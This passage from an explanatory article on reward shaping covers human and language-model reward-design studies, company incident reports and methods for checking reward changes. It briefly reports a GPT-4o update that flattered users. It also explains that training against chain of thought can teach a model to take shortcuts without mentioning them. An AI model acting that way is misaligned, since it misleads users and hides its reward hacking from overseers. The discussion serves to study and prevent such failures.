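Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

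The obvious reward, 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants shaped the reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that did as well as possible on the task. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of participants wrote a reward that was wrong for at least one layout.

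One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on most steps without the agent ever eating, even though the order of the rewards looks reasonable. Another participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. That worked when the food was close to the water. When they were nine steps apart, the agent had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, and the best policy was to stay at the water.

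According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that participants rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent would add up the ratings. In comments made while working, 83% of participants rated states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one training setup and failed in others. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With one reward, agents stayed fed at least four times as long at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99.

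The participants' rewards had the same weakness. Of 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that led Double DQN to keep the agent fed for 138,092 of a million training steps, and submitted one that led it to do so for only 1,031. This definition of failure is broad, because participants had tuned their rewards for their own settings and the researchers tested them with others.

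The experiment covers only one toy task, and an hour is a short time. But a reward with four numbers is much easier to get right than most real rewards.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, descriptions of nine MiniGrid tasks and had it write a shaping reward for each as a Python function. They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 runs, using 10 random seeds per task. In a second version, the model could revise its reward up to three times, using the results of short trial runs and a list of common mistakes. The table gives average success rates at the end of training for five of the tasks.

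| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The model's first attempt did worse than no shaping on three of the nine tasks. On the larger DoorKey task, the success rate averaged 58.3% but varied widely between rewards. Its standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues kept the training seed fixed and switched between ten generated rewards, compared with only 0.3 points when they trained repeatedly with a single generated reward.

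One of the failed rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction added up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs. In other cases the model made mistakes about the task's software, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

Revision helped a lot in this comparison, but the first attempts had used a shorter prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a full description of the software and the list of mistakes from the start, first attempts on the larger DoorKey task reached 79% with Haiku, and 91% and 99.5% with two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On KeyCorridor, they reached 52% with Haiku, 84% with Opus and 63% with DeepSeek. Revising these better first attempts made no statistically significant difference for any model on either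 task. How often a generated reward fails therefore depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

A low success rate after 3,000 runs also doesn't prove that the reward changed the best policy. The reward may only have slowed learning, as the shortest-path potential sometimes did in the earlier MiniGrid experiment.

### Reports from AI companies

AI companies have described a few cases in their own products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

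OpenAI's early assessment was that the new thumbs-up reward and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the weights can have this effect. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 30% and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the thumbs-up reward may not have been enough to cause the sycophancy on its own.

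OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

A developer can also accidentally apply a reward to the wrong part of a model's output. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed one model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. If such a signal penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can raise its reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

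A reward change that lowers performance somewhat can also be sensible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward for sticking to one language. In a test without this reward, a model with 7 billion parameters mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward prevented this, but made coding results slightly worse, while maths results stayed about the same. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

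*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a model meant to reason in many languages. When its researchers removed the reward for using the question's language, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. In both cases the extra reward was harmful if judged by accuracy alone, but the developers measured the loss and accepted it because they had other goals too.

Reports like these show that harmful changes get past the checks at leading companies, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Companies choose which incidents to publish and rarely disclose how many reward changes caused no trouble. They also can't report harm that nobody noticed. Incident counts could even be misleading, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more to disclose.

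The studies by Knox, Booth and Wang and their colleagues are better evidence because their rates are calculated from known totals. Those rates cover published driving research up to 2021, one toy task and a set of small benchmarks. They support the claim that mistakes are common when designers write rewards without a guarantee, but they don't show what share of reward changes in commercial systems are harmful.

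### Testing the trained policy on the original reward

Catching a harmful reward change requires a standard to judge it against, usually an original reward that the designer trusts. Booth and colleagues used the number of steps on which the agent was fed. Self-driving cars have no agreed standard, because a good one would have to weigh progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passenger comfort and the interests of people outside the car. A model could pass all of OpenAI's tests and still be sycophantic. If the original and altered rewards both leave out something important, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

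If the original reward is trusted, the most direct check is to train a policy on the altered reward and score it on the original. Designers should report its scores on both rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* shows why with a training run in which the reward kept rising while the model's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse.

A low score on the original reward means either that the altered reward has the wrong best policy or that the agent hasn't learned well. A designer who knows a good policy can often tell which by comparing its score with the agent's under the altered reward. Suppose an agent in the door problem takes the door. With a bonus of 5, the door scores higher than waiting under the altered reward, so the reward is the problem. With a bonus of 3, waiting still scores higher, so the agent has failed to learn. Knox and colleagues found that most of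 the eight papers they studied in detail judged trained cars by measures such as collision rates and didn't compare their returns, which makes this diagnosis difficult.

Wang and colleagues automated part of the check. Their software raised an alarm if the average altered reward was above 0.5 while the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of runs. The circling agent produced this pattern, but an agent that is making useful progress and hasn't yet reached the goal can produce it too. In a small test with three seeds, turning the alarm off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

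The alarm failed completely on simulated walking tasks, which have no definition of success. The software recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of about 2,000, so the alarm went off in every round and led the language model to remove useful parts of its reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with a check on whether returns were falling or had stalled. That stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the walking.

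Testing a trained policy also shows only the behavior the agent has learned so far. A loophole that is hard to find may not show up until the designer trains the agent for longer or uses a stronger algorithm.

### Searching for loops and comparing runs

Other checks need no training. In a small environment with known transitions, a program can treat each state as a point and each possible move as an arrow labelled with its reward, then search for a loop with a positive total reward. Standard route-finding algorithms can do this efficiently. For the bicycle with a bonus of 3, the program would find the loop of stepping forward and back, which has a total reward of 1.

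Some loops that earn a net reward are intended. A robot that patrols a building should earn reward for going round it, so the designer has to check whether the same loop also earns a net reward under the original reward function. Discounting complicates the search for harmful loops because a loop's value then depends on when the agent enters it.

Many harmful reward changes involve no loop. For example, the bonus of 5 for the door creates no loop, because taking the door ends the run. A search for loops also finds nothing in a language model's text, because every token makes the text longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state.

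In a large environment, the designer can instead pick pairs of runs where one is clearly better, add up the rewards for each, and check that the better run scores higher. Knox and colleagues' comparison between a crash and a parked car works this way. If a trained agent does something suspicious, they suggest editing a recorded run just enough to remove the suspicious behaviour and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

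The runs being compared should begin in the same state, because potential-based shaping lowers each run's return by the potential of its starting state. If two runs have returns of 10 and 8 but start in states with potentials of 5 and 0, their shaped returns are 5 and 8, so their order reverses even though the shaping is harmless. Chance can also cause false alarms, because redistributing reward between an action's possible next states can reverse the order of two individual runs without changing any policy's average return.

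The larger problem is that a reward can rank every sampled pair correctly and still have a loophole in behaviour that nobody sampled. A learning algorithm searches through far more behaviour than a designer can. People may also find it hard to say which of two runs is better, so this check works best on extreme cases.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward formulas number by number is misleading, because scaling and potential-based shaping can change every number without changing which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC in 2020 that ignores these harmless changes, and Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of such distances called STARC in 2023. Both methods put each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, remove differences in scale, and then measure how far apart the results are.

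We can use the door problem to show how STARC does this by adding a third choice at the start, quitting for a reward of 0. Waiting is worth 8.1 and the door is worth 4.

One version of STARC starts from a fixed policy, such as picking each action with equal probability, and calculates how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average. The average here is 4.03, so the three actions score 4.07, −0.03 and −4.03. Potential-based shaping shifts all three original values by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes its effect. The later states have only one action each, so their actions score zero.

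The next step divides the numbers by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5.73. This gives 0.71, −0.01 and −0.70, and removes any effect of scaling. With a bonus of 5 for the door, the values are 8.1, 9 and 0, and the same steps give 0.34, 0.47 and −0.81. Half the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers is

½ √( (0.71 − 0.34)² + (−0.01 − 0.47)² + (−0.70 + 0.81)² ) ≈ 0.31

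on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the reward | Waiting | Door | Quitting | Distance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Waiting |
| Every reward doubled | 16.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Waiting |
| Shaping with a potential of 2 at the start | 6.1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Waiting |
| Bonus of 5 for the door | 8.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.31 | Door |
| Reward of 7.5 for quitting | 8.1 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.65 | Waiting |

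In the last row, waiting is still best, although the distance is more than twice as large as in the row above. The distance reflects the values of all the actions, and a reward of 7.5 makes quitting look almost as good as waiting. An agent that switches from the door to quitting improves under this reward but loses 4 under the original one. A designer who cares only about the best policy therefore can't use a single distance to separate safe changes from unsafe ones.

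A small STARC distance limits the damage a reward change can do. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well under the new reward, its loss under the original reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most the distance times a constant that depends on the environment.

Calculating STARC requires the transition probabilities, or enough data to estimate the values of a policy. EPIC is easier to calculate because it averages over states and actions that the designer selects. It does this whether or not the environment allows the moves between those states, so rewards for impossible moves can affect the result. Unlike STARC, EPIC also counts harmless redistribution of reward between next states as a difference.

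### Fading the bonus out, or moving the advice

Designers can also phase out a bonus or other change to the reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for crashes. If the penalty is large from the start, a car that drives badly may learn to stay parked, so the designer could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The agent is then training on the original reward, so the best policy is the original one.

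However, the agent may not find that policy. Suppose the bonus of 5 for the door shrinks to zero during training. Waiting becomes the best choice again once the bonus falls below 4.1. But if the agent gave up on waiting early and still values it at zero, it will keep taking the door for a reward of 4. Fading the bonus works only if the agent explores enough afterwards and the designer leaves enough time for that exploration.

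Another approach keeps the advice out of the reward. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) first describes a flaw in a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015. That method accepts any advice in the form of a reward, such as 1 for moving right or down, and learns a potential from it during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the method left the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero.

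The learned potential Φ depends on both the state and the action, and it moves towards a value that satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward is therefore just the advice, with no protection against bad advice. The original experiments used only good advice, such as moving right and down towards a goal in the bottom right corner, so the problem couldn't show up. Testing a shaping method with deliberately bad advice is an easy way to find such flaws. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning when the correction was used.

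Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), uses the advice when the agent chooses an action and leaves it out of the reward. In simplified form, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ × advice(s, a)

where ξ starts high and falls to zero. Suppose bad advice adds 5 to the door, and the agent has learned that waiting is worth 8.1 and the door 4. The agent takes the door while ξ is above 0.82 and waits once it drops below that. The stored value of the door stays at 4 throughout, so the agent has no inflated estimate to unlearn. In Behboudian and colleagues' experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when it was misleading.

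The designer must choose how fast ξ falls. If it falls too quickly, good advice has little effect, and if it falls too slowly, bad advice wastes much of the training. The agent also collects its early experience by following the advice, so it may have little data on the actions the advice discouraged. If training stops before ξ reaches zero, the policy still depends partly on the advice, and the guarantee doesn't apply.
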